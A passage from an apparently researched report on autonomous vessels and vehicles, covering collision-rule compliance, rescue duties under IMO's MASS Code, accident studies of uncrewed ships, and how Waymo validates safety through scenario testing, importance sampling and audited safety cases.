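| Turn by at least 15 degrees (Rule 8) | 93.3% |
| Give way at 2 miles in open water and 1 mile in restricted water (Rule 16) | 83.4% |
| Require a stand-on ship to act at a CPA of 0.5 miles, six minutes away (Rule 17) | 83.4% |

Many officers wrote that any fixed number would be dangerous, because a safe distance depends on the ship, the weather and the traffic. One objection was that half a mile means something very different for a sailing boat than for a fully loaded supertanker. The worked example partly supports their doubts. A 15-degree turn at 4 miles satisfies both the proposed minimum turn and a passing distance of half a mile, but leaves only about a quarter of the distance the Nautical Institute advises in the open sea.

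The survey offered only one set of numbers, so it doesn't show that officers would reject others. Hannaford and colleagues also recruited through professional networks and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent officers in general. Only 271 of the 562 people who started the survey finished it, perhaps because it took well over an hour on average.

About 72 per cent of the officers favoured a special light to identify ships with no crew, an idea that Porathe had also proposed. Hannaford and colleagues note that this is hard to reconcile with another common view among the officers, that autonomous ships should be treated like any other vessel. If an autonomous ship behaved like a well-run crewed one, nobody nearby would need to know that it was autonomous.

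Even if the rules contain no numbers, a ship's planner needs a safe distance, as the scoring example showed. A manufacturer that picks 1 mile will get a smaller turn than one that picks 2 miles, and a stand-on ship built by the second might treat that smaller turn as a failure to give way. Human officers disagree too. Hannaford and colleagues cite a European project with about 1,500 participants, which concluded that the COLREGs are not easy to understand or apply. But a manufacturer could publish its threshold, whereas an officer's is hard to inspect.

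Software can also avoid a sharp threshold. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes a method based on fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. It combines distance, relative speed and manoeuvrability into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust". This prevents a sudden change of behaviour when a ship crosses the 2-mile mark, but someone still has to decide how quickly "early" changes to "late".

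In *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues propose numerical measures of how well a vessel complied with the COLREGs. Testers can apply these measures to recorded or simulated encounters. The law could then stay general while testers compared systems on the same scale. The measures would still influence how ships behave, because developers would tune their software to score well.

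### Learned methods and language models

A system can learn its own policy through reinforcement learning in simulation instead of comparing manoeuvres with a hand-written formula. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) gave such a system measures of collision risk to help it balance following its route against avoiding other vessels. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) covered only encounters in which the ship had to give way. It left out the stand-on ship's decision about when the other ship has failed to act, which is probably harder to learn.

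More recent work has tried to use the rules in a form closer to how people read them. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) uses a large language model to interpret navigation data and recommend manoeuvres that comply with the COLREGs. Its developers report good results across several navigation scenarios. The system only advises, so an officer can reject a bad recommendation. Learning the text of the COLREGs is easier for a language model than getting the geometry right, and an explanation of Rule 15, which covers crossing ships, is no use if the other ship is actually overtaking. Some driving models produced sensible text and then drove in a way that didn't match it, which is a reason to test the recommended manoeuvre separately from the explanation.

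In *COLREG-Compliant Machine Learning for Safe and Legal Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, Treloar, Varghese and colleagues (2025) used inductive logic programming, which learns explicit logical rules from examples. Their system learned Rule 13, on overtaking, from data about the bearings between vessels. An engineer can read the learned rule and check it against the original, but can't do this with the internal numbers of a neural network. The researchers call the work preliminary, and Rule 13 is relatively easy to learn because the COLREGs define overtaking by an exact angle, which they don't do for good seamanship.

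*Integrating rule awareness and semantic reasoning in collision-free vessel path planning* (Kougiatsos, Dhyani and Reppa, 2026) combines traffic rules with information about what things in the scene mean. A ship needs this information because its duties depend on what the other vessel is doing. Under Rule 18, for example, a cargo ship generally has to keep clear of a vessel that is fishing with nets, even one on its port side. A planner that used only positions and speeds would treat that port-side vessel as the one that has to give way.

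### Whistles and radio calls

Ships also communicate by sound. One short blast of the whistle means "I am altering my course to starboard", so hearing it could confirm that a give-way ship is turning before the turn shows on radar. In fog, a ship that hears another's signal from somewhere ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which it can steer, unless it has already established that there is no risk of collision.

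A microphone can pick up a whistle, but the software then has to separate it from wind and engine noise, estimate its direction and match it to the right ship. On some crewed ships with enclosed bridges, officers already hear outside signals through equipment. In Hannaford and colleagues' survey, 40.8 per cent of officers favoured writing such equipment into the fog rule, while 39.9 per cent preferred the existing text.

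Radio calls are harder, because people phrase them however they like. An officer might say "I'll go round your stern" to a ship he identifies only as the one on his port bow. The software would have to interpret the words, work out whether the call was meant for its ship, compare the promise with the other ship's movement, and reply. Marine Link reported in 2022 that American courts consistently hold ships liable for collisions that follow a failure to use sound signals properly or to monitor and answer the radio. In its view, it was unclear whether sound and speech recognition would satisfy the rules.

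Shore stations also use the radio. In 2015, the traffic service covering the planned route of the *Yara Birkeland*, a Norwegian container ship designed to sail without a crew, asked ships to change their plans 623 times, or between one and two times a day. Gas carriers and kayaks share narrow channels in the area.

### Trials

Trials at sea have mostly kept people on board or in a control room ashore, so the ship's record also reflects those people's decisions. In 2019, Porathe described a plan for the *Yara Birkeland* to sail first with a crewed bridge, then under remote control from a bridge ashore, and finally to navigate by itself.

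The *Zhi Fei*, which can carry 300 standard containers, began sailing short distances between two ports in China at the end of 2021. It can run autonomously, under remote control or with a crew in charge, so a completed voyage alone doesn't show whether the autonomous system, a remote operator or the crew avoided other ships. Hannaford and colleagues report that its backers intended to develop a ship for 10,000 containers if the trials succeeded.

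The DFFAS project, part of Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, built an onshore centre for controlling a fleet of autonomous ships. The ore carrier in the study involving the Korean company Avikus would instead keep its crew on board.

Distance travelled is a poor measure of how well any of these systems works, because a ship crossing an ocean may have to avoid almost no other ships for days, while a harbour ferry may meet several in an hour. Assessing the software requires the number of encounters with a real risk of collision, the passing distances, and a record of each time a human took over and why.

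### Two accidents in US Navy trials

Reuters reported on 20 August 2025 that two uncrewed boats had collided in July during a US Navy test off California. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of the second boat approaching the drifting one at high speed.

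A few weeks earlier, in a separate Navy test, an autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

A single unnamed source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and another supplier's autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment.

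If it is right, better judgement about the COLREGs might not have prevented either accident. A collision-avoidance program can choose the correct turn and still fail if its command never reaches the rudder. A CPA forecast made while a boat is moving also becomes wrong as soon as that boat stops. The second boat should have been able to correct the forecast with new measurements, but the reports do not establish whether it detected the stalled boat.

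These were small, fast military craft being tested, so we can't infer much from the accidents about how often a cargo ship would fail. But the towing accident shows that an uncrewed vessel can endanger people on other vessels. In that case, people were nearby to pull the captain out.

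## What can a ship without a crew do when people are in danger?

A ship with no crew can receive a distress call and sail to people who need help, but getting them out of the water is much harder with nobody on deck. If the ship itself catches fire or floods, there is no crew to get hurt, but also none to fight the fire. The evidence comes from treaties, legal arguments and a study of past accidents, not from an actual rescue by an uncrewed ship.

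### The duty to help

Papanicolopulu's *The Historical Origins of the Duty to Save Life at Sea* (2022) dates the codification of this old duty to two conventions of 1910. Two later treaties now contain the main rules. The Cranston Inquiry, a British inquiry into deaths in the English Channel, reproduces the wording of both in its *Legal Framework* (2025).

Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires every state to make the masters of its ships help anyone they find at sea in danger of being lost. Masters must also go as fast as possible to people in distress when they learn that those people need help. Regulation 33 of Chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) places a similar duty directly on the master, which applies to a distress signal "from any source".

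The duty has three conditions:

- Help must be possible. The SOLAS rule covers a ship that is "in a position to be able to provide assistance".
- It must be reasonable. A master who considers it unreasonable or unnecessary to go must record why in the ship's log and inform the rescue service.
- It must not be too dangerous. Article 98 does not require a rescue that would seriously endanger the ship, its crew or its passengers.

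The danger condition excuses less when a ship has no crew. A storm that would justify keeping 20 sailors away from a sinking boat justifies keeping an empty ship away only if the storm threatens the ship itself. The other two conditions may excuse more, since an empty ship can do less and its owner can argue that nobody should expect much of it.

Lloyd's List reports that a master would probably need more than commercial reasons to refuse to help, although neither treaty sets a penalty. National law can set one, and in Britain a master who breaks the SOLAS rule can go to prison for up to two years.

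### Must owners build ships that can rescue?

Some legal scholars think the duty to rescue should be lighter for uncrewed ships, because nobody is on board to pull people out or look after them. Halog disagrees in *(No) Help in Sight?*, arguing that the duty would be meaningless if an owner could escape it by building a ship that cannot rescue anyone. The duty must therefore include reasonable preparation, such as carrying suitable equipment and supplies. A state that lets its ships sail without any preparation fails to meet its own obligation.

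The disagreement is about whether a limitation the owner chose at the design stage counts as an excuse. I think Halog has the better argument because what is reasonable under Article 98 depends on the circumstances of each emergency, whereas a missing ladder, if it counted as an excuse, would excuse the ship from every rescue. SOLAS also already requires ships to have plans for recovering people from the water, so a duty to prepare is not new. But this doesn't settle how much equipment is enough.

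IMO has moved towards Halog's view. Marine Link's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports that its safety committee decided in June 2025 that uncrewed ships should be capable of assisting people in distress. The final text, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, has a short chapter on search and rescue with four requirements:

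- The master should meet the SOLAS duties on helping people in distress.
- The ship and its remote operations centre, from which people ashore can run some or all of its functions, should have a rescue plan written for that ship.
- People should be able to use the rescue equipment safely without a crew.
- The ship should be able to accommodate survivors safely until it can deliver them to a place of safety. They should have information, a way to talk to the remote operations centre, and access to whatever safety arrangements the ship has.

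In the draft that Halog analysed, the points about equipment and accommodation were ways of meeting the requirement for a plan. The final text makes them separate requirements. It still contains no figures for the number of survivors a ship should be able to take or the sea conditions in which its equipment should work.

The Code also lets a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, agree to waive whole chapters of this part, depending on how the ship will operate. A waiver could leave the ship with little means of carrying out the treaty duty, though the duty would still apply. The Code is still voluntary, but IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

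### One distress call, step by step

Suppose a fishing boat sinks and leaves four people in the water. The nearest vessel is an uncrewed cargo ship 20 nautical miles away, travelling at 14 knots. Its master is in a remote operations centre ashore.

A ship without a crew could already receive a distress call that arrives as data. DNV reports that IMO has amended SOLAS so that search and rescue information must go out over all the satellite services IMO recognises for distress communications, currently Inmarsat and Iridium. A spoken call on short-range VHF radio is harder. According to The Maritime Executive, most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret such calls, and the Code does not specifically require them to. A remote operator could listen through the ship's radio. A rescue coordination centre, the shore station that organises rescues, could also contact the operator directly,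 since these centres are supposed to have ready access to nearby ships' positions and ways to contact them.

The master decides whether to divert the ship. The software can calculate that the ship would arrive in about 86 minutes, but whether it should go also depends on who else is nearby and what they can do. If a lifeboat is 15 minutes away, the rescue centre may not need the cargo ship. Under the Code, an autonomous navigation system should not be able to change the voyage plan without the master's approval, so the software could only recommend a diversion.

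People drifting at half a knot in an unknown direction could be anywhere within 0.7 miles of the boat's last position when the ship arrives, an area of about 5.5 square kilometres. Radar is poor at detecting a head among waves, although an infrared camera may pick up its warmth. Software could flag possible sightings for a remote operator to check, but only if a camera can see the person.

The Code requires a navigation system to monitor everything "necessary for safe navigation". A swimmer poses almost no threat to a cargo ship, so a system could arguably meet this requirement without being able to detect swimmers. This matters because Article 98 also covers people whom a ship comes across without receiving a distress call.

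To approach people in the water, the ship has to begin slowing down far away and then stop close to them without hitting them or drawing them towards its propeller. A crewed ship would typically shelter them from the wind with its hull and might lower a small boat. Ordinary collision-avoidance software is designed to keep ships away from things, so a remote operator would probably have to take control.

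Delay on the link to a remote operator need not be a serious problem at low speed, because a ship doing 2 knots moves only about a metre in a second. Poor visibility close to the hull is a bigger problem, because a person right beside the ship may be below the view of its cameras. Cruise's driverless taxi in San Francisco moved off when its system had lost track of the woman underneath it, and a ship's operator could similarly start a propeller without knowing that someone was near it.

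Equipment could do some of the work of a missing crew in a rescue. A remote operator might release an inflatable raft, lower a ladder or net, and talk to people through a loudspeaker. Halog argues that a ship could also have an emergency room with food, water and basic medical supplies, and could then carry survivors to shore, though he accepts that it could not provide trained medical care. His paper is a legal argument and reports no trials of such equipment, so it shows that these measures are plausible, but not that they would work in heavy seas.

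With no crew to help, survivors would have to get out of the water largely by themselves. After 86 minutes in cold water, someone may be unable to hold a rope, let alone climb several metres up the side of a cargo ship. A raft at water level would be easier to reach, but an injured or unconscious person would still need somebody to pull them in.

If nobody can board, the ship can shelter the people from wind and waves, light the area and report their exact position to a helicopter. This help is useful, but Halog distinguishes it from the duty to go to people's rescue, which he thinks includes taking them on board and caring for them.

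Taking survivors on board creates a difficulty that the Code does not resolve. Its chapter on crewing states that the master should be physically on the ship if there are "crew or persons on board". Read literally, this would apply as soon as the first survivor climbed aboard, when the master might be hundreds of miles away. But under the search and rescue chapter, survivors should have a way to contact the remote operations centre, which suggests that the master will stay ashore.

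Shipping Australia has raised broader doubts about giving autonomous ships rescue duties, including doubts about how far people can trust the technology and how the ship, its operators and the rescue centres would coordinate. The example of the fishing crew supports the concern about coordination, because the crew's survival could depend on three groups of people who cannot see one another.

### If the link to shore fails

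Most of these steps depend on a working connection to shore. Under the Code, the link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If the link is still lost, the ship should be able to enter a predefined fallback state, the counterpart of a car's minimal risk condition. The ship's machinery should also tolerate the loss of the link.

The search and rescue chapter does not mention a lost link, so designers have to work out what should happen if the link is lost at each stage of a rescue.

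If the link fails before the ship diverts, the ship may have information about the fishing boat but be unable to get the master's approval to go there. He could approve some diversions in advance, but he could hardly verify a route to a position not yet known, so the rescue centre would have to send someone else.

During the approach, an ordinary fallback state could be dangerous:

- If the ship holds its position with its engines, its propeller may injure someone.
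- If it stops its engines, it may drift onto the people in the water.
- If it moves to a safe area, it leaves them behind.

A ship therefore needs a separate fallback state for rescues. In one sensible version, the ship would stop its propeller if it is clear of the people, release the raft, keep its lights on and broadcast its position. The right choice would still depend on the wind and on where the people are, and the ship might have lost track of them.

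If the link to the remote operations centre fails when survivors are already on board, the ship could continue to a port that the master approved before the failure. The survivors would need a radio that works without the centre to report an injury or a fire.

The Code relies on people to deal with emergencies. Human operators should be able to take control when an emergency alarm goes off and keep it until the emergency is over. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that such requirements for human oversight are hard to reconcile with the Code's definition of autonomy, and questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She analysed a draft, but the final text keeps both the definition and the oversight. When an uncrewed ship loses its link to its operators, it has to manage without that oversight.

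### A hundred accidents without a crew

Emergencies on the ship itself are easier to study because investigators have described many of them in detail. In *Towards the assessment of potential impact of unmanned vessels*, Wróbel, Montewka and Kujala (2017) used reports on 100 accidents, mostly between 1999 and 2015, to assess whether each would have been more or less likely without a crew, and whether the consequences would have been better or worse if it had still happened.

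To answer the first question, they sorted the causes into 21 categories and judged how removing the crew would affect each one. For example, they assumed that a badly planned route would be less of a problem, because software and people ashore could check it, and that faulty hardware would be more of one, because nobody on board could repair it.

| Type of accident | Cases | Less likely without a crew | More likely | No clear difference |
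|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 33 | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Fire or explosion | 24 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| Collision | 19 | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of stability, structure or buoyancy | 11 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| Flooding | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Damage to cargo | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 47 | 16 | 37 |

Nearly all the benefit is in groundings and collisions, which often happened because officers were distracted or failed to keep a proper lookout.

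To judge whether an accident's outcome would have been better or worse without a crew, the researchers looked at what the crew did afterwards. They usually judged that it would have been worse when crew members had entered enclosed spaces, rearranged equipment by hand or helped another ship's crew. They judged that it would have been better without a crew when someone had died or been seriously injured, or when the crew's presence had limited what could be done.

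On this test, 16 of the 24 fires and six of the nine floods would have been worse without a crew. In one case of cargo damage, the crew could act only because they smelled something. But in five fires, an empty ship might have done better. Crew members had died or gone missing, which delayed the release of carbon dioxide to put out the flames because the gas would kill anyone still inside.

In July 2010, a chemical on the container ship *Charlotte Maersk* overheated in the sun and exploded, starting a fire. The crew cooled the surrounding area, released carbon dioxide into the holds and opened containers to put out smaller fires. With help from other ships and an aircraft, they had the main fire under control after 24 hours. One crew member had breathing problems from the smoke, and about 160 containers were lost. Wróbel and colleagues concluded that remote operators would have found this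 fire nearly impossible to extinguish, although nobody would have had to breathe the smoke.

Under the MASS Code's fire chapter, ships should have separate means of detecting and confirming a fire, ways to measure the temperature in neighbouring spaces, and extinguishing systems that operators can control remotely. This equipment might not reach a fire inside a closed container.

### How much the study can show

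The result on collisions and groundings partly reflects the researchers' optimistic assumption that the ship's control system could handle most normal conditions and would detect unexpected situations in ample time. If a real system failed to do so, it could cause some of the accidents that the researchers expected it to prevent.

The sample also leaves out accidents that crews prevented. If an officer notices a fault and repairs it before anything happens, there is no accident report. The study therefore includes crews' mistakes but misses many of their successes, which makes an uncrewed ship look better. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge this and note that data on such near misses are not publicly available.

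However, the sample under-represented groundings and collisions, which made up 52 per cent of it but 73 per cent of accidents worldwide in 2011 to 2013. If the study's results for these accidents and for the other types also held outside the sample, correcting the imbalance would raise the share of accidents that are less likely without a crew from 47 per cent to about 60 per cent.

The judgements on consequences are harder to interpret because they combine harm to people with damage to ships and cargo. A fire that destroys an empty ship can count as worse than one a crew puts out at great personal risk. The researchers also warn that their test labels outcomes "worse" more readily than "better". They considered only 30 per cent of their results to have low uncertainty.

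Later authors have mainly used the study as a starting point. *Review of Autonomous and Remotely Controlled Ships in Maritime Sector* (Bratić et al.) cites it to support the idea that less human involvement means fewer accidents. The table supports this for groundings and collisions, but not for fires or floods. *Challenges, solution proposals and research directions in safety and risk assessment* (Montewka, Wróbel and colleagues, 2018) stresses that designers have to address the new hazards of autonomous ships before building the ships. An uncrewed ship depends much more on what its designers thought to include, because there is no crew aboard to improvise when something unexpected breaks.

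Removing the crew still has a large and direct benefit. The 100 accidents killed 63 people, including some rescuers, and many of them would not have been in danger if the ships had been uncrewed. But in one collision, a crew had to abandon their ship, and Wróbel and colleagues thought an uncrewed vessel might have had very little ability to pick them up. Even if every cargo ship sailed without a crew, people would still be at sea on fishing boats, yachts and cruise ships. They might face fewer collisions, but the nearest ship in an emergency would more often have nobody on board to help them.

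## How can safety be shown before a system goes into service?

Before a company takes the driver out of a car or the crew off a ship, it has to claim that the system will be safe enough. Its evidence comes from tests in chosen situations, but the claim must also cover the other situations the vehicle will meet in service. Gathering evidence by driving further is slow, because deaths are so rare that a fleet might need hundreds of millions of miles to show a lower death rate than human drivers. Developers therefore stage difficult situations, mostly in simulation, and then argue that the results will hold in service. Most of the detailed evidence on how well this works concerns cars.

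### Known and unknown hazards

The International Organization for Standardization wrote ISO 21448 for dangers that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, a subject engineers call the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. The crash in Tempe involved such a danger, since Uber's software ran as its engineers had designed it. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a dead sensor.

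As *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) explains, ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they make the system behave dangerously. That gives four areas:

| | The system behaves safely | The system behaves dangerously |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The car follows another at a steady gap | A child runs out from behind a van, and the car is going too fast to stop |
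| Unknown | A pedestrian wears a costume nobody tested, and the car yields to her anyway | A woman pushes a bicycle across the road mid-block (for Uber, before March 2018) |

Developers reduce the known dangers by changing the system or narrowing its operational design domain. They reduce the unknown ones by searching for them, so a failure found in testing is useful. But the number of scenarios that remain would be a misleading measure of risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not the risk. How often a scenario happens also matters, so one undiscovered scenario that happens every school day is more important than a thousand that each happen once a century.

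A scenario can also move from one area to another without anyone noticing, as happened with stopped school buses when Waymo released new software in August 2025. ISO 21448 therefore requires developers to keep monitoring a system in service, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025).

A developer has to show that the remaining risk from unknown dangers is below a chosen limit. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating that risk. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) criticises the standard's initial risk evaluation as less rigorous than the one in ISO 26262, although automated driving seems to need more rigour. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes setting limits for particular scenarios as well as for driving as a whole. Without limits for each scenario, a car that was very good on empty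 roads at night could meet an overall limit while being dangerous outside schools.

### From a description to a test

Testers usually begin with a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van". They then set a range for each quantity in it, perhaps 20 to 50 kilometres an hour for the car's speed and 3 to 10 for the pedestrian's. Finally, they pick an exact value from each range and run the test. With six quantities and ten values for each, this one description produces a million tests.

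*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo kept the number of test scenarios manageable before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Waymo favoured covering a wide range of situations over testing every variation of each one. For instance, if a vehicle pulls out of a driveway into the nearest lane, it makes little difference whether the road has three lanes or five.

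The company already had scenarios from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, so its engineers measured how the new areas differed. Pedestrians were eight to nine times as common. Groups of more than 20 people were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. The engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider swerves out of a crosswalk, or a person jumps from the back of a delivery truck. The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48 per cent of them involving pedestrians or cyclists.

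Kusano and colleagues then checked the set against test drives. They reviewed 419 events in which a human test driver took over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have collided while responding to someone else's action. The set did not cover 106 (25 per cent) of these events, including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways.

Waymo reasonably takes this as a sign that the set already covered most of what its cars would meet, but the set, though large and systematic, still missed one difficult event in four. Waymo added scenarios to cover the missing events, but that did not show how many other gaps remained. A second review, using only events recorded after the additions, would show how quickly the gaps were closing.

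Software can also search for failures by using each result to choose the next test. If the car barely stops in time from 40 kilometres an hour, the next test uses 42. This is a good way to discover unknown dangers, but each software release then gets different tests, so engineers can't easily compare releases. For that reason, Kusano and colleagues kept their set of tests fixed and relied on Waymo's other methods to search for failures.

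### Why random tests waste runs

Testers can't tell how often a car will crash just from a fixed set of test situations or a search for dangerous ones, because dangerous situations are far more common in both than in ordinary driving. To estimate a crash rate, they have to weight the results by how often each situation happens on the road.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone steps out close in front of the car once in every 1,000 times it passes a parked van. The car hits that person one time in ten and otherwise never hits anyone, so the true risk is 1 in 10,000 passes.

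A tester who simulates 10,000 random passes of a car past a van will see someone step out in about ten of them. On average, one run ends in a collision, but there is a 37 per cent chance that none does. Nearly all the computing time goes on runs in which nobody steps out.

The tester can instead make someone step out in half the runs:

1. Of 10,000 runs, 5,000 have someone stepping out, and about 500 end in a collision.
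2. In reality, this happens in 0.1 per cent of passes and not 50 per cent, so each collision counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a collision.
3. The estimate is 500 × 0.002 = 1 collision in 10,000 passes, which is correct.

The typical error is now about 4 per cent of the estimate, compared with 100 per cent for random testing. Random testing would need about 5.3 million runs to do as well.

Statisticians call this importance sampling. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) gives the general form, which can be written as:

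P = (1/N) Σ I(x) f(x) / f\*(x)

Here N is the number of runs, and I(x) is 1 if situation x ends in a collision and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of x is f(x) on the road and f\*(x) in the test. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) applied the method to situations in which other vehicles change lanes. In theory, the best test set would contain only situations that end in a collision. Testers can only approximate that set, because building it would require already knowing where the system fails.

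The estimate is accurate only if the tester has the real-world frequencies right. If people step out twice as often as the tester believes, the true risk is double the estimate, and doing more runs does not correct the error.

Oversampling can also make an unsuspected danger easier to miss. Suppose the car also collides in one of every 5,000 ordinary passes, perhaps because of how light reflects off the van. This would triple the true risk. Random testing would include 9,990 ordinary passes and have a 14 per cent chance of missing the problem. Oversampling would include only 5,000 ordinary passes and have a 37 per cent chance. The method is very efficient for known dangers, but it takes runs away from situations that everyone assumes are safe.

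Waymo's 13,000 scenarios have no frequency weights, so they can't produce a crash rate, and Kusano and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### An attentive human as the pass mark

Some collisions are unavoidable, so a safety test can't require a car to avoid them all. Waymo compares its cars with the NIEON driver, a computer model of a human who is unimpaired and, unlike any real driver, always has their eyes on the conflict.

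The model's response time depends on how quickly a situation becomes surprising. If the car ahead brakes, for example:

1. The driver starts out expecting the car ahead to keep going.
2. Evidence against this builds up as the brake lights come on and the gap shrinks. Analysts mark when the surprising evidence begins and when it is complete, and the time between the two is the ramp-up time.
3. The response time is a + b × the ramp-up time. Waymo's researchers chose a and b to fit recorded crashes and near-crashes in which human drivers had their eyes on the road.
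4. The model brakes, reaching 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.3 seconds. It tries this in a straight line, swerving left and swerving right, and Waymo counts the best result.

The best-known results from this comparison are out of date, because they describe Waymo's software from 2021 and 2022. They cover Chandler roads with speed limits of up to 45 miles an hour. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. Engineers reconstructed 91 of them, and 72 were suitable for simulation.

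In 2021, Waymo put its software in the place of road users in these crashes. When the software replaced the road user whose surprising action had started the conflict, it avoided all 52 collisions, mainly by not doing what that person had done. When it replaced the person who had to respond, it avoided 32 of 39. Of those 39 cases, 20 needed no emergency manoeuvre, three ended with another vehicle hitting it from behind, and 16 called for hard braking or steering. In 2022, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran the NIEON driver through the same 16 cases in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*.

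| | Waymo's software | NIEON driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Reduction in risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two crashes is very weak evidence. The injury estimates are more persuasive, since Waymo's software did better in all six crashes that at least one of the two failed to avoid. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across another's path, so they may reflect a single strength. Waymo also ran the simulations itself.

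The comparison doesn't assess how fast the car should have been going, because the NIEON driver starts at whatever speed Waymo's software had chosen. In one crash, the original human driver was travelling just below the speed limit and Waymo's software at the limit. The NIEON driver started at the higher speed and had a higher injury risk than the original human. Waymo's estimate for the Santa Monica collision doesn't assess the choice of speed either.

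Human crashes are also a poor guide to failures that only software has, such as the one behind Waymo's school bus recall.

Later in 2022, Waymo used the NIEON driver model as the pass mark for its 13,000 scenarios. Its cars had to do at least as well as the model at avoiding both collisions and serious injuries in each of 35 groups of scenarios, and Kusano and colleagues report that they did. Waymo set a faster response time for the model in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, which made those groups harder to pass.

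Research on the model has continued. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) proposes ways of computing surprise, which could replace some of the marking by hand. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025), whose corresponding author works at Waymo, models how drivers choose, time and carry out a manoeuvre in three kinds of conflict between vehicles. This would be a fairer stand-in for a human than the 2022 version, because no human can try every swerve and keep the best, as that version does.

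Even with a clear pass mark, somebody has to interpret the results. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new release of Waymo's software had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The older version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, since it still met the pass mark. The decision may well have been right, but Waymo made it about its own car and despite the higher collision count.

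### The safety case

A safety case puts such reasoning in writing. The American standard UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, set out how Waymo writes its own. A short chain in that style, put together from Waymo's published work, might be:

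- **Claim:** When another road user causes a sudden conflict, the car avoids collisions and serious injuries at least as well as the NIEON driver.
- **Argument that this is a reasonable standard:** An attentive, sober driver would prevent much of the harm in such conflicts. The evidence is the 84 per cent reduction in serious injury risk in the Chandler crashes.
- **Argument that the car meets it:** The car did at least as well in every group of scenarios. The evidence is the 13,000 simulations, plus about 70 scenarios that Waymo repeated on a test track with dummies to check the simulator.
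- **Limitation:** The tests leave out broken sensors and conflicts that the car itself causes.

Because of this limitation, other claims have to cover sensors and the car's own mistakes. The safety case also needs an argument that its claims together leave out nothing important, and unknown scenarios are hardest to deal with in that argument.

The main objection is that the developer both writes the argument and judges it. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to collect evidence that it is. UL 4600 also lets the developer decide what "safe" means. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that the standard defines it as having an acceptable risk as defined by the safety case, which the developer writes. The standard does, however, list many unusual conditions for developers to consider.

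Waymo's template has a column for limitations and another for which alternatives the company rejected and why. These columns should make weak arguments easier to notice, but Waymo's staff fill them in. Favarò and colleagues describe their publication as a methods paper, not the safety case itself, so an outsider can see how the argument works but cannot check whether the evidence supports it.

### Who checks the argument

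UL 4600 requires an independent assessment as well as a self-audit, but the assessor may be an employee of the company, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman illustrates the risk with an imagined assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, will get a large bonus if the launch is on time and has threatened to fire anyone who objects. Koopman would call a review independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. UL 4600 has rules that help, such as requiring assessors to disclose conflicts of interest and barring them from assessing a design they worked on.

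Koopman also asks what happens when the assessor's answer is no. If managers can launch anyway, the assessment is only advice.

Companies have begun to hire outside auditors. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and spent several days observing remote assistance. They concluded that both programmes followed the industry's best-practice guidance.

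This was mainly an audit of processes. It can establish that Waymo has a sound method for writing and reviewing claims, but not that its cars are safe. About two months after the announcement, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. A good programme can still produce a wrong answer, so the incident doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake. To find out how often assistants are wrong, an auditor would have to check a large sample of their answers. Republic World's *Waymo To Defend Self-Driving Safety Record, Warn on China* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer cited the independent audit in testimony to the US Senate in February 2026, while two federal agencies were investigating the company.

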